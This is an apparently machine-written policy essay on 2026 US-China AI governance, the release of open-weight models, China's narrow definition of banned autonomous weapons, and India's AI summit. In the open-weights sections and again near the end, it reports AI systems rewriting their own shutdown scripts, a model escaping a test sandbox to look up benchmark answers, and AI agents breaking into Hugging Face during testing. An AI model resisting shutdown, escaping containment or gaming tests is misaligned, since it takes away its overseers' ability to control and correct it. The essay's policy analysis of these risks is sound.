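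Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. Trump told NBC that they both thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that "we didn't get into the definition" (BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026)). This is Trump's account, not a joint text. Xi called for the two countries to address AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). Three days before the meeting, the United States had tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips.

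### Washington's own rejection

In Shenzhen, Trump also said that he opposed strong regulation meant to control or suppress superintelligence, adding, "Frankly, I won't allow that." He had been blunter on 26 September, after the Washington summit, when he said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to the Al Jazeera report *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). He likened fears about AI to "hoaxes", among which he counted global warming, and preferred not to work with China on the technology: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

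By the same test, Trump's position is closer to validity contestation than anything the Chinese foreign ministry said. He disputed the danger, refused to slow down and rejected global rules. He refused because of the American lead, and did not suggest that a fairer procedure or a different forum would change his mind. His later support for "minimum guardrails" softens this position a little, but he did not say what they should be.

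The dispute does not divide the West from everyone else. The call for a slowdown came from an American, and Al Jazeera reports that other American technology executives and some lawmakers agreed with it. When 21 governments, including Finland's and Singapore's, asked in September for mandatory tests before release, neither of the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, joined them. Both had declined to bind their own developers. The American president openly refused, and Chinese officials sent the question to the UN.

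Trump's position also helps to explain the Chinese reaction. Amodei had offered Beijing a joint slowdown alongside continued chip controls. The American government had rejected the slowdown and was already enforcing the controls. The commerce ministry was wrong to treat the essay as official policy, although the essay's position on chips closely matched that policy.

### Fairness or catching up

Lizzi Lee, a China specialist at the Asia Society Policy Institute, questioned the fairness of the United States seeking China's cooperation on frontier safety while restricting its access to computing power. "What exactly does that cooperation look like?" Lee asked. Lim (2026) argues in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* that Beijing wants to take part as an equal when countries set the standards. This view fits the foreign ministry's milder replies on 15 September and 8 December,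 and the earlier finding that disputes over norms escalate when procedures seem unfair.

Even an equal slowdown would favour whoever is ahead. If American developers are six months ahead of Chinese ones and both sides halve their speed, Chinese developers will need a year instead of six months to reach today's American level, and the Americans will have advanced by the same amount in that time. Chip controls that bind only China may widen the gap. A Chinese official could sincerely object to such a slowdown, however seriously they took the dangers of AI.

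A critic would reply that "unfair" only means that a slowdown would stop China catching up. Bessent said in May that China was interested in guardrails because the United States led in AI. On that view, Beijing talks about safety to slow the leader and avoids any duty that would slow China. Its preference for the UN fits this view, since neither of the UN's new AI bodies can make binding law and a consensus among all states could take years. China's targets for adopting AI and the Party's habit of calling development its "first priority" also support this view.

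Beijing's failure to make a counteroffer is better evidence for this suspicion than its choice of forum. China could borrow the climate principle of "common but differentiated responsibility" and propose that the leading developers slow down first, or it could offer to accept inspections in return for chips. Its spokespeople did neither in their reported replies to Amodei. Still, they had little reason to offer terms while the American president was refusing any slowdown.

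Beijing's complaint about fairness explains why the first Chinese reply was so angry, but not why the later ones offered no terms. An American offer to relax some chip controls in return for a verified slowdown on both sides would help show whether the complaint is sincere. It would look sincere if Beijing negotiated over the details, and like a cover if Beijing found a new objection. Washington has made no such offer, and it introduced new chip restrictions in November.

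## Open-weight models and the dispute over release

Chinese and American companies disagree about how to release their models. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models on their own servers and sell access. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai usually publish theirs, so anyone with enough computing power can download a model, change it and use it for any purpose.

### The staged-release norm

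The leading American laboratories share a norm that developers should keep a model's weights private, test the model before releasing it, give a small group access before the public, and withdraw access if something goes wrong.

No single law or treaty sets out this whole norm. The Seoul commitments cover testing but allow companies to publish weights, and American law also allows this. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes a January 2025 US rule that would have required licences to export the weights of advanced closed models. The rule did not apply to published weights, and the US government withdrew it before it took effect.

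The norm therefore depends on the practices of a few companies, which also have a commercial reason to follow it, since free copies compete with paid access. Webster (2026) observes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that American companies keep even their less advanced models closed. Safety is a weak explanation for that if equally capable models are already free to download.

Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* describes a range of openness, from models that only the developer can use to models that anyone may download, under licences of varying strictness. Few developers also publish their training data and code, though many people think a model isn't open source without them. When Chinese officials speak of "open source" AI today, they mostly mean open weights.

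### Why nobody can recall published weights

A developer that runs a model only on its own servers can spot criminals using it to break into hospital networks, then close their accounts, add a filter or switch the model off for everyone. If the criminals have downloaded the weights, they run their own copy. The developer cannot see their requests or fix that copy, and does not know who else has one.

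Downloaded weights also come without the developer's filters, which run on its servers. In November 2026 Concordia AI tested whether a DeepSeek model would interfere with its own shutdown. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that the model tried to rewrite its shutdown script 12 per cent of the time with the provider's guardrails and 40 per cent of the time without them, as in the downloaded version.

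Testers may also find a problem only after a model's weights are public. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026, and in August the model broke out of a British test environment to look for a benchmark's answers online. A company with a closed model could have suspended access while it investigated, but Moonshot could not recall the published weights.

Running such a model is expensive, which gives some protection. Webster notes that the most capable ones can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity. An engineer at Zhipu (Z.ai) told Cheung and Wang that publishing weights changes little because so few people can run them at scale. The cost rules out most amateurs, but not a rich criminal group or a government, and the weights remain available as hardware gets cheaper.

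TC260 warns in version 3.0 of its safety framework that people may remove, weaken or bypass an open model's safeguards, and that nobody can update every copy. But it also criticises closed models in the same paragraph. It says that their makers design the safeguards alone, and that these safeguards are hard for outsiders to audit, impossible for users to adjust, and poor at judging context.

After the July break-in at Hugging Face, the company used Z.ai's open GLM-5.2 to analyse the attack because more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful, according to The Straits Times. The case illustrates the complaint about context, since a filter that blocks questions about hacking can also block people investigating an attack.

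### The Chinese case for openness

Xi told the Shanghai conference in July 2026 that countries should encourage open source and sharing. Webster warns against reading this as a promise to publish everything, because Xi's next point was about keeping AI secure and controllable. The wording also goes back to a 2017 plan, which officials wrote before large language models existed.

Chen and Gu (2026) were less guarded in their state media article, *China advances global AI governance on all fronts*. They began their account of China's strengths with Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model that they called the world's largest open-source model. They treated its release as a national achievement and did not discuss how others might misuse it.

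Some Chinese scholars call open weights a "digital public good". Zhang Huibin, a law professor whom Cheung and Wang quote, also expects countries that use the models to "naturally accept" the technical standards and rules that come with them. That would give China influence over those countries, which makes the releases look less disinterested. Even so, downloads of Chinese open models overtook those of American ones in 2025, and Singapore's national AI programme built a model on Alibaba's Qwen.

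China's best argument for open-weight models is that they reduce dependence on foreign suppliers. In 2026 the US Commerce Department placed an export-control order on Anthropic's core models, and a Shenzhen government trade bulletin reported in early July that the order had been withdrawn. A bank in Jakarta that rented such a model would have learned that Washington could cut off its access, which nobody could do if the bank ran a copy on its own computers. The same reasoning appeals to Beijing at home, because Chinese ministries, banks and the armed forces can run an open model offline on secret data.

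Chinese officials dispute the validity of only part of the norm. They reject the idea that a responsible developer must keep its weights private, but not testing before release. For GLM-5.3, Z.ai combined such testing with eventual publication of the weights.

### How far behind open models are

The lag between closed and open models matters because it gives defenders time. While only closed models can find a certain kind of software flaw, companies can repair their systems before open models give everyone the same ability.

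Britain's AI Security Institute estimated the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The institute still warned of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity. In December the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated from general benchmarks that the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was only about three months behind the best public closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

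These estimates measure different abilities, so they can all be right. On one coding test, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* gives K3.1 Pro 65.7 per cent, against 66.4 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Chinese models have been weaker at hacking. British and American government testers ran the older K3 through a simulated attack on a company network that required it to break in, steal passwords, move between machines and finally remove data. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models.

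### Removing cyberattack data from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot tried to limit misuse of K3.1 Pro by removing material about cyberattacks from its training data. For comparison, it also trained a version with that material left in. Both versions then took Moonshot's in-house test, in which a model tries to exploit real software flaws. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the results.

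| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash (open-weight) | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts had a small effect. The new model gained about 48 percentage points on K3, roughly five-sixths of the 57 or so it would have gained without them. A model that is good at programming will probably also be good at breaking programs, even if nobody gives it hacking manuals.

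Moonshot said it wanted to avoid extending what freely available models can do, a more modest aim than making the model harmless. By that standard the cuts worked, because they moved K3.1 Pro from above DeepSeek's open model to just below it. Someone with the right data and enough computing power could still train the missing skill back in, though that takes more effort than switching off a filter.

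### Principle, business or chips

There are three common explanations for why Chinese companies publish their weights, and they predict different behaviour when a Chinese model reaches the frontier.

| Explanation | Prediction at the frontier | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Principle: knowledge should be shared | The company publishes as before | Moonshot published K3.1 Pro, but Alibaba kept Qwen4-Max closed |
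| Commercial strategy: openness wins users and trust | The company closes its best model once customers will pay for it | Fits Alibaba well, Moonshot less well |
| Chip controls: the company cannot serve the world from its own computers | The company publishes for as long as chips are scarce | Fits Moonshot, but Alibaba and ByteDance face the same controls |

Principle explains the least about why Chinese companies release model weights. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed. Alibaba has published most of the Qwen family but held back Qwen 3 Max. In mid-November 2026 it also withheld the weights of Qwen4-Max, which it presented at launch as a rival to the best American models. Even Moonshot attached a restrictive licence to K3, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*.

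Companies have been candid about their commercial reasons for releasing open weights. In an interview cited by Cheung and Wang, Li Zixuan, a product director at Zhipu, said the firm kept its flagship model closed in 2024. Its leaders changed their minds after the open R1 model made DeepSeek famous. Li said that a company has to "expand the cake first", and that Americans would not accept a paid service from a Chinese firm they could not inspect. Chinese media reported that engineers at Alibaba wanted to publish everything, while managers cared more about revenue from access.

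Chip controls make this strategy more attractive. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had only five per cent as much computing power as the United States. A company that is short of chips struggles to serve foreign customers while it trains its next model. If it publishes the weights, customers can run the model on their own chips. Chinese chipmakers can also tune their products to a published model. But the controls better explain why Chinese models are cheap than why they are open. Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, credited the shortage with forcing the firm to concentrate on research and efficiency (Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026)), but a company can just as easily keep an efficient model closed.

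Business differences therefore seem to best explain why some companies publish and others don't, while the chip shortage helps explain why the government has encouraged those that do. The test is incomplete because K3.1 Pro matches leading American models in some kinds of coding but remains behind them in hacking. If Washington relaxed its controls and Moonshot then stopped publishing, the chip explanation would look much stronger.

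### Supporters in America and critics in China

Many American companies defend open-weight models, including Chinese ones. The Little Tech Association, a group of nearly 200 Silicon Valley companies, asked the White House in summer 2026 not to restrict Chinese open models. Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta sent their own letters opposing early regulation of open-source AI, according to *No Barriers Can Stop Open-source AI Tide* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily. These companies also have commercial interests, since small companies save money with free models and Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs them.

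China has its own critics of unrestricted release. Cheung and Wang describe a discussion at the Supreme People's Court in May 2026, where Gu Lingyun, an AI scholar in Beijing, worried that nobody can trace or recall weights once they are published. Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers of rules. Developers would only have to register ordinary open models. Frontier models would face security reviews and export controls, and in principle developers would not publish technology that bears on national security. Another scholar, Huang Li, wants a list of models that nobody may publish, including any whose weights could help make biological or chemical weapons or find weaknesses in computer systems.

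### Beijing's draft export rules

On 16 October 2026, China's ministries of commerce and of science and technology proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's catalogue of controlled exports. The proposal would ban the export of technology for using AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and require a licence to export AI that helps find software vulnerabilities.

For now the draft favours openness. In published answers, a commerce ministry spokesperson promised automatic licences for open-source releases and said the controls would not cover technology already public. The spokesperson also promised extra help for WAICO members. Installing a restricted model on a foreign customer's computers would count as an export, but letting the customer use it over the internet would not.

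Companies had to begin registering certain transfers immediately. Within a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them overseas, according to an account linked to the state broadcaster and cited in *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) interprets the draft as a signal that Beijing could stop the flow of open models if it chose. That seems right, since officials receive a registration before each release and could later review it instead of granting a licence automatically. They might also decide that a general model able to write malware contains the prohibited technology, which would presumably rule out an automatic licence.

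The ministry justified the controls partly as a way to keep AI under human control. In Acharya's terms, this is a graft: the catalogue is an established tool of trade policy, revised by the ministry several times since 2001, and it has gained a safety purpose. But it still covers only technology leaving China, and a model can endanger Chinese hospitals without being exported.

In July, officials had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether to go further and stop foreigners from downloading weights while still letting them use the models online (OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*). Such a rule would undercut China's argument about dependence, because the bank in Jakarta would rely on a server under Chinese control, and Beijing could cut it off as easily as Washington could.

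### Could a capability threshold satisfy both sides?

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a policy intended to limit what it releases while keeping its preference for open weights. Approval to offer a model online no longer counts as approval to release its weights. Before any open release, testers remove the external guardrails and examine the model for four dangers: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. DeepSeek then grades the model separately for each danger.

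| Tier | Ability in the area of danger | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard safety checks |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below leading closed models | Analysis against red lines, safeguards, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | Equal to or above leading closed models | Not allowed unless the analysis documents a safety margin below the red line, and the committee approves |

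Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, reports that DeepSeek will not release a model if the risks are unacceptable. This promise is firmer than the guidance that Z.ai and Concordia AI wrote for developers in general, because DeepSeek made it about its own models. But it covers the release of models, not their training. The company's ethics committee also consists of its own staff, who invite outside experts when they think it necessary.

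If DeepSeek's testers relied on that test alone, Moonshot's figures would put K3.1 Pro as released in tier L1 for cyberattacks, because it scored below an existing open model. The version without the cuts would be L2 or higher.

Such a threshold gives each side something it wants. Developers who worry about irreversible mistakes get tests of models with their guardrails removed and a point at which publication stops. Governments that want access keep a steady supply of free models without having to trust an American company. If the current lag persists, the delay would usually last months rather than years.

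DeepSeek defines its tiers by comparison with other models, which is a weakness. The reasoning behind L1 is sound for a single release, since one more model with an existing ability adds little danger. But each L2 release raises the level of ability that counts as L1, and each advance in closed models raises the threshold for L3. Only the red lines are fixed, and they do not apply to L1 models.

Huang's proposed list would set fixed limits, and both sides could probably accept the part about biological and chemical weapons. The part about finding weaknesses in computer systems would be much harder to agree on. Read literally, it would forbid K3.1 Pro and V4.1-Flash, which anyone can already download. The same skill also helps defenders repair their systems.

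Both sides would also need to believe the test results. DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of numerical limits and has not promised to publish its full safety-margin analyses. Chinese officials already distrust foreign test reports. A joint test would help, but any single developer could still defeat the agreement. If DeepSeek withheld an L3 model and a rival in any country published a stronger one a month later, the withheld model would drop to L1, and DeepSeek's policy would allow the company to publish the weights after the standard checks.

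## China's narrow definition of unacceptable autonomous weapons

China's diplomats rarely ask for a worldwide ban on any kind of AI, but autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, are an exception. In April 2018 China told a UN meeting in Geneva that it wanted a treaty prohibiting the use of fully autonomous weapons. A few days earlier it had published a definition with five characteristics, and few armies would want a weapon that had all five.

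### The talks and China's call for a ban

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on landmines, blinding lasers and other weapons. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new protocol. They began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014 and later handed the subject to a Group of Governmental Experts.

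The demand for a ban came mainly from outside the West. A report by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2018) lists 26 states that supported one. Apart from Austria and the Vatican, all were in Latin America, Africa, the Middle East or Asia, including Brazil, Egypt, Ghana and Pakistan. China was among the last to join the list.

In *The position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation* (2016), China supported a binding protocol on autonomous weapons and urged states to agree on a definition of them. On 13 April 2018, its delegates said for the first time that they wanted to negotiate and conclude a ban on using them, according to a campaign statement published by Human Rights Watch (2018). The ban would not cover development or production, so a country could still build and store the weapons.

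Elsa Kania, an American specialist on the Chinese military, wrote in Lawfare that China's position paper from the same week did not mention support for a ban. The paper did contain the definition, which she called very narrow.

### The five characteristics

China repeated the five characteristics four years later in China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), with almost the same wording.

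| Characteristic | Meaning | A weapon lacks it if |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | It carries enough explosive, or other means, to kill | It only observes or jams |
| Autonomy | No human intervenes or has control at any point in the task | A person keeps some control during the task |
| Impossibility of termination | Nobody can stop it once it has started | It has a working off switch or recall signal |
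| Indiscriminate killing | It kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets | It attacks only certain kinds of target |
| Evolution | It learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond human expectations | Its software stays fixed, or changes only as expected |

China's definition is very narrow if a weapon must have all five characteristics, though it would be very broad if one were enough. In 2018 China used these characteristics to describe lethal autonomous weapons in general. An academic article quoted in the forum post *China's position on autonomous weapons* calls them "essential features", which suggests that a weapon must have all five to meet the definition.

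In its 2022 paper, China suggested a legal instrument to prohibit weapons "with all of the five characteristics", so a weapon missing any one of them would fall outside the proposed ban. The paper introduces the list with the words "include but not limited to", which leaves room for more characteristics. Adding a sixth required characteristic would narrow the ban further, and the ban would widen only if states accepted a new characteristic as an alternative to one of the five.

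Under China's 2018 definition, a weapon had to have all five characteristics to count as a lethal autonomous weapon, so the talks did not concern weapons that lacked even one. In 2022 China applied the same list only to "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and accepted that other autonomous weapons also needed rules.

China called autonomous weapons outside this definition "acceptable". They may be highly autonomous, but they must always remain under human control, be able to be suspended by people at any time, and comply with the laws of war. Those laws require an attacker to distinguish soldiers from civilians, avoid excessive civilian harm and take precautions. Each country would choose its own measures for these weapons "based on their own national situation". China argued that general bans could weaken countries' legitimate defences, since a weapon may be autonomous at some stages of an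 attack without striking indiscriminately.

Some weapons fit neither of China's two classes. A weapon that chooses its targets carefully but that nobody can reliably suspend is not acceptable, because people must be able to suspend acceptable weapons at any time. It also falls outside the unacceptable class, because it does not kill indiscriminately.

### What joining conditions with "and" does

Requiring a weapon to meet all five conditions can make the ban very narrow. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are 10,000 designs for autonomous weapons, that each condition is met by 30 per cent of them, and that the conditions are independent of one another. The share that meets all five is 0.3⁵ = 0.00243, or about 0.24 per cent, so the ban would cover about 24 of the 10,000 designs.

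If a design needed only one of the five characteristics to be banned, the ban would cover 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 per cent, of designs. Whether the drafters join the characteristics with "or" or "and" can therefore determine whether the ban covers most autonomous weapons or almost none.

In practice, the five conditions are not independent. A carelessly built weapon might both lack an off switch and hit the wrong people, so more designs might meet both conditions than the calculation suggests. Even so, the share of designs that meets all five cannot exceed the share that meets the rarest one. The rarest is probably impossibility of termination, because a commander has little use for a weapon that keeps attacking after a ceasefire or turns on friendly troops. If one design in a hundred is impossible to terminate, the ban covers at most one in a hundred.

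The percentages also don't account for how designers would react. If a definition covers only weapons with every listed characteristic, a manufacturer can avoid the ban by removing any one of them, and it will remove the one that matters least to its customers. Adding an off switch would usually be enough to avoid the ban.

### A drone that can be recalled

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, proposed different limits in May 2021. It recommended banning any autonomous weapon that either has effects people cannot adequately predict or targets human beings. It would allow other autonomous weapons under strict limits on their targets, on the location, duration and scale of their use, and on their use where civilians are present. People would also have to supervise them and be able to switch them off in time.

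The table compares how China's proposed ban and the ICRC's proposal treat a hypothetical drone and four variations on it. The drone patrols a road for two hours and fires, without human approval, at anyone it identifies as carrying a rifle. An operator can call it back by radio.

| Imaginary drone | China's proposed ban | ICRC proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Hunts people with rifles, and an operator can recall it | Not banned | Banned, because it targets people |
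| Hunts people with rifles, but jamming blocks the recall signal | Not banned, though not "acceptable" either | Banned, because it targets people |
| Hunts only tanks, and an operator can recall it | Not banned | Allowed within the limits |
| Was built to hunt tanks but learns in flight, so nobody can predict what it will attack, and an operator can recall it | Not banned | Banned, because it is unpredictable |
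| Kills anyone it meets, learns beyond its makers' expectations, and nobody can control or stop it | Banned | Banned |

The disagreement is clearest for the first drone. It has a recall signal, attacks only certain people and does not learn, so it lacks at least three of the five characteristics. China could call it acceptable if it also complied with the laws of war. The ICRC's proposal would still prohibit it, even with the recall signal, because the drone selects which person to kill without human input.

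A recall signal may also give people less control than it appears to. One operator watching 200 such drones could recall all of them but could not judge each attack before it happened. This would still meet the condition in China's paper that a person be able to suspend the weapon, since the paper doesn't require that person to understand or approve the attack.

In the same 2022 paper, China urged the experts to distinguish weapons aimed at equipment from weapons aimed at people. A drone that attacks tanks would fall in the first group, and one that attacks riflemen in the second. China did not use this distinction in its own two classes.

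Some Western governments also proposed a narrow ban. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, seven European states, including France and Germany, proposed in 2022 to outlaw lethal weapons operating "completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command". The drones with a recall signal would probably fall outside that ban too. But the European ban did not require a weapon to be indiscriminate or able to learn, and the seven states wanted the rules for all other autonomous weapons to preserve human responsibility and appropriate human control. Under China's proposal, each government would decide how to regulate those other weapons.

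### When a ban is hollow

China's proposed ban would affect almost nobody's plans, mainly because of two of the five characteristics it uses to define unacceptable weapons. Armies have their own reasons to avoid weapons they cannot stop, and the laws of war already forbid indiscriminate attacks. A weapon with all five characteristics would therefore be illegal to use even without a new treaty.

A ban can still constrain states when nobody has used the weapon yet. China's own model, the Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons, is an example. States adopted it in 1995, before lasers designed to blind soldiers had become common on battlefields, but Chinese and American developers had already built lasers that could do this, so the protocol made countries give up weapons they could have had. It forbids using or transferring the weapons but not making them, much like the ban on use that China requested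 in 2018.

The test of a ban is whether it would make any government or company change its plans. China's ban would not stop any autonomous drones that can distinguish between targets and be recalled, which are the kind that armies are likely to want.

China's position looks like applicatory contestation, since it disputes only which weapons a ban should cover. In practice, it has nearly the same effect as rejecting a ban, even though Chinese delegates have said they want one.

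### China's votes at the UN

The UN General Assembly passed its first resolution on lethal autonomous weapons in December 2023. In committee, Egypt's delegate insisted that an algorithm must not be in full control of decisions to kill or harm people, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023).

China abstained on the next resolution, in December 2024. Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024) lists 14 other abstentions, including India, Iran, Israel, Poland and Ukraine. Only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against it.

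The Assembly adopted a third resolution on 1 December 2025 by 164 votes to 6. China and six other states abstained, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). The United States, Israel, Russia, Belarus, Burundi and North Korea voted against.

The 2025 resolution called on the parties to the weapons convention to finish a set of elements for a future agreement, "with a view to future negotiations". Stop Killer Robots was disappointed that it did not start those negotiations (*156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, 2025). A government that had wanted to negotiate a ban since 2018 could easily have voted for such a modest text, but China abstained. It may have disliked a passage that encouraged states to hold further exchanges without confining them to the convention, but the abstention alone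 is weak evidence of its reasons.

Judging by its other votes that day, China is probably not hostile to UN action on military AI in general. It did not vote against or abstain on a resolution to hold informal talks about AI in the military domain. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against another resolution, which demanded human control over the command systems of nuclear weapons, but China, the fifth recognised nuclear power, did not.

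### The November 2026 decision in Geneva

In early September 2026, the 128 parties to the convention agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons. The text was not yet public when Geo News carried AFP's report, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Lex International, a Geneva group that funds work on the issue, named the United States, Russia, India and Israel, but not China, as key opponents of treaty negotiations.

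Pressure for a binding treaty was high by then. In August the UN Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC had jointly warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line" (The Irish Times, *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*, 2026). Brazil, Mexico, Panama and four Western countries proposed opening negotiations at the convention's review conference in November.

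That conference ended on 21 November with a weaker decision. The parties agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to making it binding, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", while Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate".

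JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) blames American and Russian opposition for the outcome. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, puts more of the blame on Russia. China did not block the decision, although the consensus rule allowed it to.

The decision gives China's definition another chance of being adopted. The experts now have two years to write rules that every party can accept, including the governments that resisted binding ones. The parties can most easily agree on a ban that requires none of them to give anything up.

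### Can a narrow ban grow?

The best defence of China's approach is that states can agree to ban a small group of weapons now and widen the ban later. In 2022 China warned that the broader the discussion became, the harder it would be to get any result, and the years since have mostly confirmed this. A treaty on the worst weapons would establish that some autonomous weapons are illegal and set up regular meetings where governments could propose additions. China encouraged states to work out more specific criteria for autonomy and evolution, which could make the scope of the initial ban clearer.

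The history of landmine rules offers some support for this argument. The convention restricted landmines in 1980, and its parties tightened the rules in 1996. States that wanted a full ban on anti-personnel mines got one a year later, but only through a separate treaty negotiated without the convention's consensus rule. The largest military powers, China, Russia and the United States, never joined it.

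Widening a ban on autonomous weapons could be harder still, because by the time governments return to the subject, some will have bought large numbers of the drones that the first version allowed. Any one of those governments could veto the change. China did not widen its own proposed ban between 2018 and 2022, although it began to discuss rules for other autonomous weapons.

Critics worry more about what a narrow ban would legitimise. The maker of a drone that hunts people but can be recalled could argue that governments had considered such weapons and chosen to allow them. A ban on one weapon does not make every other weapon legal, and China's paper requires acceptable weapons to comply with the laws of war. But using the word "acceptable" and leaving the details to each country make the manufacturer's argument easier to make.

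How much harm a narrow ban does therefore depends on the rules for the weapons it leaves out. If those rules were binding and as strict as the ones the ICRC proposes, it would matter much less that the ban covers so few weapons. If those weapons were left to weak national rules, the ban would be nearly all that states had agreed on, and it would mainly reassure people who didn't know how little it covers.

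### What carries over to an AI red line

A red line for AI models would have the same problem if it applied only when every condition was met. If it forbade only models that copy themselves without permission, resist shutdown and also cause mass deaths, a developer could release a model that did the first two without violating it, as long as the model had not caused mass deaths.

Impossibility of termination can also be applied to AI models, where it would be a more useful condition than it is for weapons. No army wants a missile it cannot stop, but developers can build a model that resists shutdown without wanting one. China's safety framework reports that some models have already rewritten their own shutdown scripts. A ban on systems that nobody can stop would therefore affect some real AI work, provided that it did not also require the four other conditions.

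China's evolution criterion is relevant to models that improve themselves, but its wording would make a poor test. Whether a system has exceeded human expectations depends on what its developers expected, so a developer could avoid a violation by claiming to have expected whatever the system did. A red line would need a measure that outsiders could check.

The criteria of lethality and indiscriminate killing come from the laws of war and do not transfer to general-purpose AI models. A model can shut down a hospital's computers or help a criminal make a virus without carrying an explosive or choosing a target on a battlefield. A ban limited to use would also be unsuitable, because a model can cause harm before it is released. An autonomous weapon in a locked store is fairly safe, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during testing, before anyone had put them to ordinary use.

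China's description of acceptable weapons is a better starting point than its ban. It requires that people be able to suspend a weapon at any time, and a weapon that fails this condition alone is unacceptable in the ordinary sense. If states prohibited weapons that fail it, the jammed drone would be illegal, and so would an AI agent that its operators could not shut down. So far, China has asked each country to apply the condition to its own weapons in its own way.

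## India and the change of the AI summits from safety to impact

A government that hosts a summit can change the norms discussed there without disputing them. In February 2026 India hosted the fourth summit in the series that began at Bletchley Park. More governments endorsed its declaration than that of any earlier summit, and the declaration does not contain the word "safety". Most of the shift away from safety had already happened a year earlier at the Paris summit, which France and India co-chaired.

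### What a host decides before anyone arrives

The host chooses the summit's name, which influences whom governments send. They might send scientists and security advisers to an "AI Safety Summit" but ministers for industry or development to an "AI Impact Summit". The host also picks the topics of the working groups that prepare the summit. If those groups work on farming and jobs, leaders will have texts on those subjects to approve.

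Who attends a summit also affects what it focuses on. Fathom's *The Biggest AI Summit Yet* contrasts Bletchley, a small invitation-only meeting, with New Delhi, which had more than 250,000 registrants and 400 official sessions. A few dozen specialists in catastrophic risk could dominate a meeting like Bletchley, but not one as large as New Delhi. According to *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026), the New Delhi summit ran from 16 to 20 February. This overlapped with Chinese New Year, which probably kept some Chinese experts at home.

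Finally, the host usually controls the draft. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a draft that European delegations received six days before the summit opened, is almost identical to the final text, and its section on security is exactly the same. A minister who arrived in New Delhi wanting to add a sentence on loss of control would have had to reopen a text that dozens of governments were ready to endorse.

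A summit host cannot make other states sign a declaration, and the United States and Britain refused to sign France's. But it is hard for other states to oppose a host's decision to leave a subject out. The host can keep a duty off the agenda without disputing that the duty is valid or that it applies. Because nobody has to argue that developers may release dangerous models, those who support a duty not to release them have no argument to answer.

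### The four summits compared

The number of references to AI safety in the summits' main declarations fell from 15 to none in just over two years, according to a count by Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, an essay collection from the think tank Carnegie India.

| | Bletchley (November 2023) | Seoul (May 2024) | Paris (February 2025) | New Delhi (February 2026) |
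|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | AI Safety Summit | AI Seoul Summit | AI Action Summit | AI Impact Summit |
| Main subjects | Risks of frontier models | Frontier risk, with innovation and inclusion | Public-interest AI, jobs, energy, governance | Seven themes, one of them safe and trusted AI |
| References to safety | 15 | 14 | 6 | 0 |
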